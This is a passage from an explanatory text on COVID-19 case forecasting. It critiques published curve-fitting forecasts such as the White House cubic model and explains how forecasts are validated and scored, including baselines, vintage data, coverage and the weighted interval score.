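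The smoothing, which restarted from the latest count each day, did well one day ahead, with a median error of 53 cases when the total was in the thousands. Its forecast to 30 August is a straight line that adds about 1,308 cases a day and reaches 174,796, with a 95 percent interval from 36,505 to 313,087. Chile had reported more than 400,000 cases by then, more than twice the forecast made four months earlier.

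### Fars Province and Iran

*Assessment of the outbreak risk, mapping and infection behavior of COVID-19* (Pourghasemi, Pouyan and colleagues, 2020) applied ARIMA and polynomial models to the same Iranian data. The study mainly mapped which counties were most at risk in Fars, a southern province of about 4.9 million people. It also fitted a cubic to the province's cumulative count and a quartic to Iran's, each over about 107 days ending in June 2020.

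The slope of a cumulative case curve is the number of new cases a day. The Fars model is a cubic, so its slope is a parabola, and the parabola's peak is the turning point. Pourghasemi and colleagues put this at day 134. Their day count for the province starts around 26 February, so day 134 is about 8 July, four weeks after their last observation. For Iran, they reported only that the turning point was much later.

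On the fitted curve, new cases rise throughout the period with data. The later peak follows from the choice of a cubic. When the coefficient of t³ is negative, new cases follow a parabola that must eventually turn down, whatever the epidemic does. Because a parabola is symmetric, new cases on the curve return to their day-0 level by day 268, in the second half of November 2020.

Iran instead reported roughly 2,500 new cases a day in July, about as many as in mid-June, and more than 10,000 a day by mid-November. These are national figures, and a province can peak at a different time, but it seems unlikely that cases in Fars declined steadily through the summer and autumn while the country had its largest wave up to then.

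The ARIMA results in the same study show that a high R² can mean little. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, and adjusted R² is reduced slightly for extra coefficients. The adjusted R² was 0.999 for Iran and 0.645 for Fars province, but the model for Iran uses the cumulative count and the one for Fars uses differenced data.

Even a poor forecast can score an R² of 0.999 on a cumulative count. If a total rises by the same amount every day for 107 days, forecasting each day's total as the previous day's gives an R² of 1 − 12/(107² − 1), or 0.999, even though that forecast always predicts no new cases. The 0.645 is more informative because it measures how well the model tracked the daily changes. Leaving Iran's count undifferenced also means that the model's long-run forecast returns to a fixed average, though very slowly, because its autoregressive coefficients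 sum to 0.999.

Pourghasemi and colleagues warn that their models are better suited to judging the authorities' measures than to predicting future values, and that the expected decline could reverse if those measures slackened. The warning about prediction is sound, but it also applies to their case for the measures. They cite the province's earlier turning point as evidence that quarantine was working, and that turning point was itself a prediction.

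### Twenty-eight countries

Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, fitted curves to cumulative case counts from 28 countries, nearly all chosen because they had the most cases in mid-March 2020. They used only the early part of each epidemic, before public health measures visibly changed its course. They tried a quadratic, an exponential, a plain square (a multiple of t² plus a constant), and the Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped and approaches its plateau slowly.

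The Gompertz curve had the best in-sample fit, with a mean R² of 0.998, compared with 0.992 for the quadratic and 0.957 for the exponential. It was also the hardest to estimate reliably. The software found no overall fit for two countries, and for others it estimated an implausible plateau, such as 0.33 percent of India's population. Fitting a Gompertz curve requires estimating where cases will level off, and data from early in an epidemic contain almost no information about that.

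The exponential forecasts were much less accurate. The exponential curve fitted to Portugal's first ten days of data projected 34 million cases by the end of the period studied, in a country of 10.3 million people. The actual count was 23,683, while the quadratic projected 24,957 and the Gompertz curve 18,953. In 15 countries the exponential was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 at least once, while the quadratic never overshot by more than a factor of 3.3.

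A quadratic does better here because its percentage growth slows automatically. If the total is proportional to t², it grows by about 2/t a day, which is 20 percent on day 10 and 5 percent on day 40. Real epidemics also slowed in the spring of 2020, as people reduced their contacts. Blanco and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the virus spreads only within a limited distance of each infected person. If an outbreak grows outward at its edge at a constant speed, its area increases with the square of time. They do not claim that either explanation is established.

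Their main result is that the quadratic accurately forecast the total half of the time up to ten days ahead. They counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell inside the range they calculated from the 95 percent confidence limits of the fitted coefficients. A range labeled 95 percent that contains only half of the outcomes is much too narrow. It is narrow, as one would expect, because it reflects only uncertainty about the coefficients, and the overlap between cumulative totals makes that uncertainty look smaller than it is. For seven-day totals of new cases, the success rate was 63 percent.

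The design of some comparisons also favours the quadratic. For forecasts of a final total, like Portugal's, the final day was 1 June or the last day before the quadratic's R² dropped below 0.95, so the test left out the period in which the quadratic no longer fit well. A separate test without this restriction ran up to 60 days past each fit. In that test, the exponential was also reasonably accurate for about ten days, then quickly became less accurate.

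The quadratic had an average error of 30.2 percent over eight weeks of the American epidemic, better than eight of the 18 other models it was compared with. Blanco and colleagues attribute this mostly to the epidemic being poorly controlled in those weeks. They say the quadratic cannot predict the end of a wave and can identify it only when its forecasts fail. They suggest using it as a baseline for other forecasts, which seems about right.

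### A quadratic in the logarithm of new cases

Applying a quadratic to the logarithm of new cases removes several of the absurdities. The model is

ln N(t) = at² + bt + c

where N(t) is the number of new cases on day t. Horvath (2020), in *Remarks on a data-driven model for predicting the course of COVID-19 epidemic*, showed that the main formulas of a published forecasting model by Norden Huang, Fangli Qiao and Ka-Kit Tung all follow from this one equation. The daily growth rate on the logarithmic scale is 2at + b, a straight line. If a is negative, growth starts out nearly exponential and then slows by the same amount each day, reaching zero at the peak, on day −b/(2a). Total cases equal the peak number multiplied by √(π/−a). As with any model of logarithms, the forecast can never be negative, and with a below zero it can never explode.

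Such a curve is a Gaussian, or bell curve. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* traces its use for epidemics to William Farr, who described a "Law of Epidemics" in an official report on England and Wales in 1840. In Farr's version, the growth factor shrinks by a constant ratio each period. According to *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, one study applied this to American AIDS cases up to 1987 with a ratio of 0.8647. With that ratio, if cases multiply by 1.5 in one year, they multiply by 1.30 in the next, then by 1.12, and then by 0.97, when they start to decline. The curve falls almost to zero within eight years of its peak, but American doctors were still diagnosing tens of thousands of AIDS cases a year in the early 2000s.

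The best-documented COVID-19 example is *When will the Covid-19 pandemic peak* (Linton, 2020), by the Cambridge economist Oliver Linton. In early April 2020, he fitted the log-quadratic to new cases in 191 countries and found that it described China's epidemic well. He predicted that the United Kingdom would peak within two weeks at around 8,000 cases a day and have a little over 255,000 cases in total.

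Those two numbers give the bell a standard deviation of about 13 days, so new cases should have fallen below 100 a day within six weeks of the peak. The forecast of the peak was reasonable, but at the end of May the United Kingdom was still reporting well over 1,000 cases a day, and its total had passed 255,000. In a University of Cambridge comparison of the forecasts with a single day's reports, the British count was within the model's bounds, while India, Canada and the United States had significantly more new cases than predicted.

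The weak assumption is that cases fall as fast as they rose. An epidemic need not do this, particularly when a lockdown ends the rise and people then gradually return to normal. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* describes an early American model of deaths that made the same assumption. In Spain and elsewhere the actual curves had flat peaks and slow declines, and the model's totals were too low.

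Taking the logarithm doesn't help either when there are too few data points. Fitted to 100, 200, 280 and 340 new cases, the log-quadratic puts the peak on day 3 and forecasts less than one case on day 12. Changing the last count to 350 barely alters this forecast. The forecast is now stable, but it shows the epidemic ending even though new cases rose every day on record.

A more flexible variant adds higher powers of t to the logarithm. *COVID19-world*, an online application for plotting national epidemics, used such a curve and raised the polynomial's degree to four as the pandemic went on, presumably because a single bell curve cannot fit a second wave. The application projected no more than three days ahead.

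### The White House "cubic model"

On 5 May 2020 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers posted a chart of daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States, with three projections from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington and a red curve labelled "cubic fit". Kevin Hassett, a former council chairman who had returned to the White House as an adviser, had made the curve. Days earlier the Washington Post had reported that people who knew of his model said it showed deaths "essentially going to zero by May 15" (reprinted in Mediaite's *FLASHBACK*, 2020).

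Hassett denied that the curve was a forecast. In an interview transcribed in CNN's *Dramatic Shift, Models Project More Deaths As States Reopen* (2020), he said his team wanted to see how IHME's projections were doing, so he smoothed the "really wiggly" daily counts to make the comparison easier by eye. He also denied that anyone had used the curve to make decisions, although the Post had reported that the administration relied on it in part to justify reopening the economy. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) quotes him telling the New York Times that the method was "just a canned function in Excel, a cubic polynomial". A week later, at an event recorded in Brookings Institution's *Reopening the Coronavirus-Closed Economy* (2020), he said the smoothing "was never, ever presented to anyone as a forecast".

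This defence is partly right. The council's post called the curve an exercise to help visualise the data, and daily deaths had a strong weekly cycle that made the trend hard to see. In StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley accepts that a cubic might be useful for that. But there is no reason to extend a smoothed line past the last observation, and the one on the chart continued through the end of May.

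Lumley gives the equation, with t as the day of the year:

ln(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393t³ + 0.00804t² − 0.329t − 0.865

The fitted curve peaks around 20 April. It gives about 70 deaths for 15 May, when the Washington Post's data show 1,491, and fewer than one a day by 25 May. Extended backwards, the same equation gives more than 30 million deaths for 1 December 2019. Lumley argues that the fitting procedure takes no account of the direction of time, so there is hardly more reason to trust the curve in June than in December. Hassett himself told the Brookings Institution audience that a fitted curve keeps rising until the peak becomes visible in the data.

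The cubic also smoothed the existing data poorly. The blog Just the Social Facts refitted it to the logarithm of deaths and got nearly the same curve, then added a fourth-power term, which was clearly significant. The quartic fitted better and declined more slowly from its peak. This matters because the council had used its chart to conclude that IHME's curves "matched the data fairly well", even though those curves disagreed with one another. IHME's 27 March projection implied about 500 deaths a day in mid-May, its 5 April projection at most 200, and its 4 May projection about 1,500. The cubic resembled the 5 April projection, while the quartic was closer to the 4 May projection, which proved almost exactly right. Yet the quartic gave a bad forecast when the blog extended it to 15 May, and the blog used that result to argue against predicting with polynomials at all.

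## Testing a forecast against later data

The cubic curve for American deaths looked plausible on a chart but was badly wrong within two weeks. To judge a forecast, researchers have to compare it with counts that had no influence on it. The four main tests, from weakest to strongest, are in-sample fit, a single held-out block, rolling-origin evaluation, and real-time forecasts under rules registered in advance.

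### In-sample fit and a held-out block

In-sample fit is how closely a model matches the data used to estimate it. A model that fits poorly is unlikely to forecast well, but a good fit is only weak evidence for a model, because adding terms can be enough to produce it.

A held-out block is a stretch at the end of the series that the researcher sets aside before fitting. In *SARIMA Model Forecasting Performance of the COVID-19 Daily Statistics in Thailand* (2022), Duangchaemkarn, Boonchieng and colleagues fitted seasonal ARIMA models to 123 days of counts from the Omicron wave, from 1 December 2021 to 2 April 2022, and kept the next 28 days, from 3 to 30 April, for testing.

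A good result on a single 28-day block of later data shows that the model could forecast one period from one origin. The 28 daily errors amount to little more than one observation, because a model that overestimates growth on 2 April will forecast too many cases on most of the following days.

### A rolling-origin schedule

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from successive dates, each time using only earlier data. With the Thai series and a seven-day horizon, the schedule would be:

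| Forecast origin | Data used for fitting | Days forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 1 December to 2 April (123 days) | 3 to 9 April |
| 9 April | 1 December to 9 April (130 days) | 10 to 16 April |
| 16 April | 1 December to 16 April (137 days) | 17 to 23 April |
| 23 April | 1 December to 23 April (144 days) | 24 to 30 April |

At each origin the researcher refits the model, forecasts the next seven days and records the errors. If the researcher chose p, d and q by looking at the data, they have to repeat that choice at each origin. Otherwise the forecast of 2 April uses a model chosen using data from late April. A longer horizon leaves fewer origins. For 14-day forecasts, the last usable origin is 16 April.

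Duangchaemkarn and colleagues tested their chosen model in four seven-day blocks. Its average error was 17.69 percent, compared with 7.26 percent when they selected it. The lower figure apparently describes the model's fit to past data. They suggest that a rapid fall in cases during the last week may have affected the result, but four blocks are too few to tell whether that week was unusual.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020 as a forecast origin for 306 American hospital regions. Their basic autoregressive model predicted a region's case rate from its current value and the values 7 and 14 days earlier. They refitted it every day to only the latest 21 days of data, because the relationship between past and future cases might change. The forecasts from these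 206 origins are not independent, because those from neighbouring days share most of their data and many regions went through waves at the same time.

### Forecasts made in real time

Even a careful rolling-origin evaluation benefits from hindsight. A researcher working with 2020 data in 2022 knows that a winter wave came and may choose a model that can produce one. A real-time forecast avoids this because the forecaster publishes it before anyone knows the outcome. Petropoulos and Makridakis posted forecasts of this kind on Twitter.

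*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) sets out three principles for testing forecasts. Forecasters should work in real time, since retrospective tests often make methods look better than they are. They should state their uncertainty, because a pandemic is hard to predict. Studies should compare several methods run by independent teams.

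The study's evaluation plan was registered on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Each week, teams used data up to Monday and submitted their forecasts by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The first target week ended on 17 October and the last on 19 December, which gave ten one-week-ahead forecasts and nine two-week-ahead forecasts for each country.

The plan fixed the main score, data source and baseline before there were any results. It also gave any team that skipped a week the worst score that any other team got for the same target, so nobody could gain by skipping difficult weeks.

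Bracher and colleagues still had to make changes during their study. They added two further baselines later, and they took the final week of data from national sources because the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control stopped publishing daily data on 14 December. In the American death forecasts covered by *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, teams made or updated 230 of 3,555 submissions more than 24 hours late. They attested that they were correcting coding errors and had used only data available before the deadline.

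### Splitting the days at random

Researchers often test machine-learning models on a random fifth of the data. With a series of daily case counts, this tests whether the model can fill gaps between known days, which is much easier than forecasting.

If a researcher removes 20 percent of days at random, about 64 percent of the removed days still have both neighbours in the fitted data (0.8 × 0.8). In the earlier example, the cumulative counts were 1,000, 1,200, 1,440 and 1,728. If the third is missing, the average of its neighbours gives 1,464, an error of 1.7 percent. But extending the last daily increase for a week gives 3,744, which is 40 percent below the 6,192 that continued growth of 20 percent a day would give.

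Bowdoin College's *Polynomial regression and the COVID-19 epidemic*, an exercise for mathematics students, models cumulative American deaths. Its sample solution first fits polynomials to a random 80 percent of days and tests them on the rest. A cubic has a typical error of about 160 deaths. The errors on the fitted days and the test days are similar for every degree up to thirty, so this test does not show that a polynomial of degree thirty might forecast poorly.

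The solution then fits a fifth-degree polynomial to 100 days of data and tests it on the next ten. The polynomial predicts that cumulative deaths will eventually fall, which is impossible. The exercise is based on an article by Hari Singh and Seema Bawa, who fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to 140 days of data. Their polynomial has a negative leading coefficient, so its forecast total must eventually fall too.

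Bowdoin College recommends testing a forecast on the end of the series. It recommends random splits for estimating missing days within a series, such as public holidays without a report.

### Choosing the model on the test data

Researchers often try several models on the held-out data and report the error of the best one. On average, this error is too low as an estimate of the model's error on new data, because the model was chosen partly for happening to suit those days.

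Duangchaemkarn and colleagues compared 36 seasonal ARIMA models. Suppose 36 models each have a true average error of 20 percent, and chance shifts each model's error on a given test block by about 4 percentage points. If those shifts are independent, the best of the 36 will have a measured error of about 12 percent. On the next test, its error would return to around 20 percent. Real candidates fitted to the same series tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

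Using three periods instead of two solves this. With the Thai data, a researcher could fit the candidate models to the counts up to 5 March, choose the one with the lowest error from 6 March to 2 April, refit it, and use the later April counts only once, for the final test. Duangchaemkarn and colleagues selected their models mainly by AIC, which needs no held-out data. But they write that they based the coefficients on the best match between the forecasts and the testing data, so their April test may not have been fully independent.

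Choosing the test period after seeing the results has a similar effect. Blanco and colleagues did this when they ended some of their comparisons where the quadratic stopped fitting well.

### Using counts that did not exist yet

A researcher who downloads a case series a year later gets corrected figures that forecasters did not have at the time. McDonald and colleagues give an example from the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, where the Johns Hopkins data showed a spike in the case rate in October 2020. A major correction on 19 October removed the spike and changed earlier figures too. A forecaster working the day before the correction would have had to decide whether the spike was real.

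On 24 November 2020, the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to the record. According to Bracher and colleagues, two teams based in Poland took this into account in their forecasts and the other teams did not. If someone later moved those cases to the correct weeks, the problem would not affect any model in a retrospective test.

The solution is to save each version of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that stores two dates with every observation, the day the events happened and the day the figure was issued. A researcher can retrieve the series as it stood on, say, 28 September 2020. Economists have tested forecasts on such "vintage" data for decades.

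McDonald and colleagues ran their evaluation on both the final data and the vintage data, meaning the figures available when each forecast was made, to measure how much later revisions affect the results. Scores were up to 10 percent better on the final data, and the ranking of models also changed. Two indicators based on medical insurance claims were about equally useful on the final data, but one was better on the vintage data because its early figures needed less correction.

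The one exception was the data on Google searches about loss of smell or taste. Google began to publish these figures only in September 2020, and at least a week late, but the test used the final values with no delay. This was also the only indicator that improved the forecasts on average when cases were rising. Some of that improvement may come from using the figures before they would have been available.

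Using final data is reasonable if the researcher says so and is asking a narrower question. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* compares models of hospital admissions on final data and describes this as an idealized setting. But *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns that such tests can "over-promise utility". Another approach is to forecast the corrections themselves, as Tang, Rumack and colleagues do in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (2025).

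Corrections also change the outcome against which a forecast is scored. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, repeated their main comparison without the weeks whose counts had changed since first publication and got essentially the same results. This suggests that the corrections had little effect on the scoring, but it does not show how the teams would have done with corrected data.

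### A test window with only one trend

A model that extends the current trend will do well as long as the trend continues. If the whole test period falls within a steady rise, the test doesn't measure how the model performs at a peak.

The comparison between models also depends on the test period. German cases were flat for roughly half of the ten weeks that Bracher and colleagues studied, so a baseline that predicts no change was hard to beat. German deaths rose fairly steadily over the same period, so the models looked better against that baseline.

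Including a change on purpose can make the test harder. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* suggests fitting models to data from before a new variant and testing them on the Delta or Omicron wave. However, according to the American evaluation of death forecasts, a window made up only of turning points is misleading because it rewards a model that always predicts dramatic changes. To avoid this, Lopez and colleagues kept all the weeks, labeled each one as rising, peak, falling or low, and reported scores for each phase as well as overall.

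### The last-value baseline

A low error can mean that the model is good or that the series was easy to predict. If a region with 100,000 cumulative cases adds 2,000 the next day, even a forecast of no new cases is only 2 percent off.

A forecast with a high error can still be good. If new cases double in a week, repeating last week's number is 50 percent too low, so a model that is 25 percent too low has halved the error. Duangchaemkarn and colleagues call their 17.69 percent error good based on a general scale for percentage errors, but such a scale doesn't account for how hard Thai cases were to predict that April. The error from repeating the previous week's counts over the same four blocks would be a fairer standard.

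The usual baseline repeats the last observed value. For an epidemic, this should be the last number of new cases. Repeating the cumulative count predicts no new cases, which almost any model can beat. The baseline should also use weekly totals, or the count from the same weekday a week earlier, because a Sunday count is a poor forecast for Monday.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub created its baseline in May 2020. Its central forecast for each of the next four weeks is the latest weekly count, and its intervals are based on the size of past weekly changes. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus that uses the same type of baseline, describes how to calculate the intervals. The researcher lists the past week-to-week changes, adds a copy of each with the opposite sign to the list, and takes the quantiles, cutting off any forecast values below zero.

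For example, suppose a region reported 1,000, 1,300, 1,200, 1,600, 1,800 and 2,300 new cases in six successive weeks. The changes are +300, −100, +400, +200 and +500. Adding the mirror images gives ten values from −500 to +500, centred on zero. Without them the baseline would predict a rise, since four of the five changes were positive. Leaving out the largest value at each end leaves eight of the ten, so a rough 80 percent interval for next week is 2,300 ± 400, or 1,900 to 2,700. (A real baseline would use more than five changes.)

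The researcher can widen the interval for later weeks, as a random walk forecast does. Bracher and colleagues instead used the same width for all horizons, estimated from the last five observations.

A researcher then divides the model's average error by the baseline's error on the same dates. A ratio below one means the model was more accurate than the baseline. McDonald and colleagues' best models, including those that used extra indicators, were about 20 percent better than the baseline one week ahead and 10 percent better three weeks ahead.

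A flat forecast is easy to beat during steady growth, so Bracher and colleagues added two other baselines. One continues the growth between the last two observations, and the other uses the exponential smoothing method of Petropoulos and Makridakis. A complicated model that cannot beat these baselines is of little use for forecasting.

### How published studies tested their forecasts

*An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA* (Nixon, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 136 papers that made predictions for the United States, its states or its counties. It reported that 16 of the 63 papers with predictions up to four weeks ahead, or 25 percent, did not compare their forecasts with later data that the model had not seen. Lopez and colleagues cite this as about a quarter of published models, but the figure applies only to those 63 papers. The review did not assess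 longer projections in this way, because they depend on assumptions about the future that may not come true.

Many of the 47 papers that tested their forecasts used weak tests. Only seven compared their model with a baseline, and 16 evaluated a single model without any comparison. Six checked whether their forecast intervals contained the outcome as often as they should. Among all 63 short-term papers, 39 showed a forecast from only one date, and 14 covered more than two months.

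Testing was probably worse in the wider literature, because Nixon and colleagues reviewed only papers from journals in the top tenth of their fields by citations and 17 preprints from Forecast Hub teams. They also excluded papers that fitted a model without forecasting anything. The hub teams did better. Only one of their 14 short-term papers relied on a single date, and seven covered more than two months. Submitting forecasts every week presumably made it easy to test them over a longer period.

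### The EPIFORGE guideline

Nixon and colleagues recommend that researchers follow EPIFORGE 2020, a checklist for papers on epidemic forecasting. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) describe its development in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. A steering committee drafted 20 items, and 46 specialists and users of forecasts scored them from 1 to 10 in three rounds by email in late 2019. Items that averaged 8 or more were kept, those below 5 were dropped, and the rest were decided at a meeting in January 2020. The final list has 19 items.

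Several items concern testing. Authors should state whether they made the forecast in real time or retrospectively (item 4), describe and justify the validation (item 10), compare the model with a benchmark where possible (item 12), justify the horizon (item 13) and present the uncertainty (item 14). Item 16 encourages them to publish the forecasts with a time stamp, so others can check that the forecasts came before the outcomes.

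EPIFORGE is a reporting standard, and Pollett and colleagues stress that it does not advise researchers on how to forecast. A paper could follow it and still use a random split, as long as the authors described and tried to justify it, though readers could then at least see the problem. Pollett and colleagues also accept that a benchmark may not be available for a new disease. This seems too lenient for case counts, since anyone with a series to forecast can carry its last value forward as a benchmark.

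## Measuring forecast error and uncertainty

The choice of error measure can change whether a forecast beats a baseline. Studies of ARIMA and polynomial forecasts mostly use the mean absolute error (MAE), root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which all measure the error of a single predicted number. The forecast hubs mainly use the weighted interval score (WIS), which also accounts for the forecaster's stated uncertainty.

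### Absolute, squared and percentage errors

If f is a forecast and y the outcome, then over n forecasts

MAE = (|y₁ − f₁| + … + |yₙ − fₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[((y₁ − f₁)² + … + (yₙ − fₙ)²) / n]

MAPE = 100 × (|y₁ − f₁|/y₁ + … + |yₙ − fₙ|/yₙ) / n

MAE is the average number of cases by which the forecasts missed. RMSE is also measured in cases, but it squares the errors, which gives large misses more weight. Four misses of 100 cases give an MAE and an RMSE of 100, while three perfect forecasts and one miss of 400 give an MAE of 100 and an RMSE of 200. RMSE suits a user for whom one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same total. MAPE is the average miss as a percentage of the actual case count.

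The best forecast also depends on which of the three measures is used. Suppose a region is equally likely to have 100, 200 or 600 new cases next week. The median is 200 and the mean is 300. Over many such weeks, three possible forecasts would score as follows.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 294 | 44% |
| 200 | 167 | 238 | 56% |
| 300 | 200 | 216 | 100% |

The median has the lowest MAE, the mean has the lowest RMSE, and the most optimistic forecast has the lowest MAPE. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that this holds generally, with the best forecast for MAPE lying at or below the median. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had a slightly lower MAE, and a MAPE about 18 times lower, than one who knew the process and always gave the true mean. Gneiting recommends that evaluators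 announce the measure in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean or median.

*Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) compares model-based forecasts one step ahead with naive ones, and one of the naive methods had lower absolute and percentage errors. The model-based forecasts were means, which probably put them at a disadvantage on both measures. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) calculates RMSE, which favors means, from the forecast medians. For case counts, the mean usually lies above the median, so this can make a good forecast look slightly worse.

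MAPE has two further faults. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, point out that the error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100 percent, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. A forecast of 1,000 cases when 3,000 occur is 67 percent off, but a forecast of 3,000 when 1,000 occur is 200 percent off. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, note that percentage errors are infinite or undefined when the outcome is zero, as in Middlesex County's weekend reports. Weekly totals usually avoid the zeros, but choosing models by MAPE still favours those that forecast too few cases, which is a bad tendency in a growing epidemic.

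### Regions of different size

RMSE and MAE are numbers of cases, so they usually grow with the region. Neither allows a fair comparison between a large region and a small one. Take a model that forecasts weekly new cases in two regions:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Model's RMSE | 5,000 | 400 |
| RMSE per 100,000 people | 50 | 80 |
| Baseline's RMSE | 4,000 | 800 |
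| Model's RMSE ÷ baseline's RMSE | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The average RMSE is 2,700 and depends almost entirely on Region A. If the model's error fell by 10 percent in A and doubled in B, the average would still improve, to 2,650.

Armstrong and Collopy cite a later analysis of the M-Competition, a well-known forecasting contest, which found that five of its 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings of the methods. In their own test, they ranked forecasting methods on several separate samples of economic series. The RMSE rankings from different samples had an average correlation of only 0.20, while rankings based on how often a method beat a random walk had a correlation of 0.70. They estimated that it would take 170 annual series to rank methods by RMSE as reliably as counting wins against a random walk did with 18.

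Dividing the errors by population is the simplest remedy. In the example, this shows that B has larger errors per resident. But it does not account for how hard each region was to forecast, since two regions with the same population can be at different stages of an epidemic.

Dividing by the baseline's error on the same dates roughly accounts for this. The model's error is half the baseline's in B but larger than the baseline's in A, where a planner would do better to repeat last week's count. The division should use average errors, because a ratio calculated for a single date can be enormous if the baseline happened to be almost exactly right on that date. Armstrong and Collopy limited each ratio to between 0.01 and 10 for this reason.

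The geometric mean is better than the ordinary average for combining error ratios from several regions. If a model has half the baseline's error in one region and twice the baseline's error in another, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the baseline.

Hyndman and Koehler propose the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of one-step naive forecasts on the data used for fitting. This denominator is zero only if the series never changed. MASE is harder to interpret at longer horizons because the denominator comes from one-step forecasts. A two-week-ahead forecast with a MASE of 1.5 may still beat a baseline at the same horizon.

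Another option is to leave some regions out of the average. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* averages over only the 50 American states. National forecasts would have dominated the averages because the national numbers are so large. Small territories would have distorted them the other way, because teams could lower their average error by making easy predictions of zero or very few deaths there.

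### How cumulative counts flatter a forecast

Suppose a region has 100,000 cumulative cases at the forecast origin and 110,000 ten days later, and the forecast was 105,000. The error is 5,000 cases, or 4.5 percent of the actual total. But the region had 10,000 new cases and the forecast included only 5,000, so it missed half of them. A forecast of no new cases would have been off by only 9.1 percent of the actual total.

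The percentage error also shrinks as an epidemic goes on. If the region starts with 1,000,000 cases and everything else stays the same, the error is 0.5 percent. A model can therefore seem to improve through 2020 and 2021 without forecasting new cases any better. A very high R² for a cumulative series, as in the Fars study's model for Iran, has the same cause.

A percentage error in cumulative cases can look small because the total includes cases reported before the forecast began. Dividing the forecast's error by the error of a sensible baseline avoids this problem, because the earlier cases cancel out of both errors. Suppose a region's cumulative count rises from 100,000 to 110,000 in ten days, after rising by 8,000 in the previous ten. A forecast of 105,000 is only 4.5 percent off, but its error of 5,000 is 2.5 times that of a baseline that repeats the previous increase and forecasts 108,000.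 The result depends on the baseline, since the same forecast has a ratio of 0.5 against one that assumes no new cases.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that errors in cumulative forecasts build up over time, so the longest horizons can dominate an average across horizons. They suggest reporting each horizon separately.

### Coverage and interval width

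MAE, RMSE and MAPE ignore the prediction interval. The simplest check on an interval is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Of fifty 80 percent intervals, about forty should contain the outcome. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, call forecasts with too little coverage overconfident and those with too much underconfident. The direction of the misses is also useful. An 80 percent interval should have about 10 percent of outcomes above it and 10 percent below, so if every miss is above the interval, the model is forecasting too few cases.

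Researchers have to read coverage together with interval width, because a forecaster can get good coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. An interval from zero to the region's whole population will contain every weekly count. A forecaster who publishes that interval in four weeks out of five, and an interval of impossible values in the fifth, will have exactly 80 percent coverage and no information in any forecast. Among forecasts with the right coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most informative.

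Coverage is also unreliable when calculated from few forecasts. With ten independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated 80 percent interval will contain all ten outcomes about 11 percent of the time, and six or fewer about 12 percent of the time. Epidemic forecasts are not independent, which makes coverage even less reliable. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts based on wastewater, calculates coverage for one date at a time, as the share of locations whose interval contained the count. If a new variant raises cases everywhere at once, nearly all the intervals can miss, so fifty locations give far less evidence than fifty independent forecasts. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work because forecasts are often correlated.

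Overall coverage can also hide large differences between periods. If 80 percent intervals contain every outcome in quiet weeks and 60 percent of outcomes in an equal number of surge weeks, their overall coverage is exactly 80 percent, even though they are too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow during surges, when hospitals most need them.

### The weighted interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

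IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α for each case between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval, which is 10 per case for an 80 percent interval (α = 0.2) and 40 per case for a 95 percent interval (α = 0.05).

These multipliers make the score proper, which means that forecasters cannot expect to do better by reporting something other than their true belief. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper limit of an 80 percent interval by one case. The width increases by 1, and the penalty falls by 10 if the outcome is above the interval. The change improves the expected score only if the chance of that outcome is more than 10 percent. The best upper limit is therefore the count that the forecaster thinks the region has a 10 percent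 chance of exceeding.

The WIS combines the interval scores for K intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K] / (K + ½)

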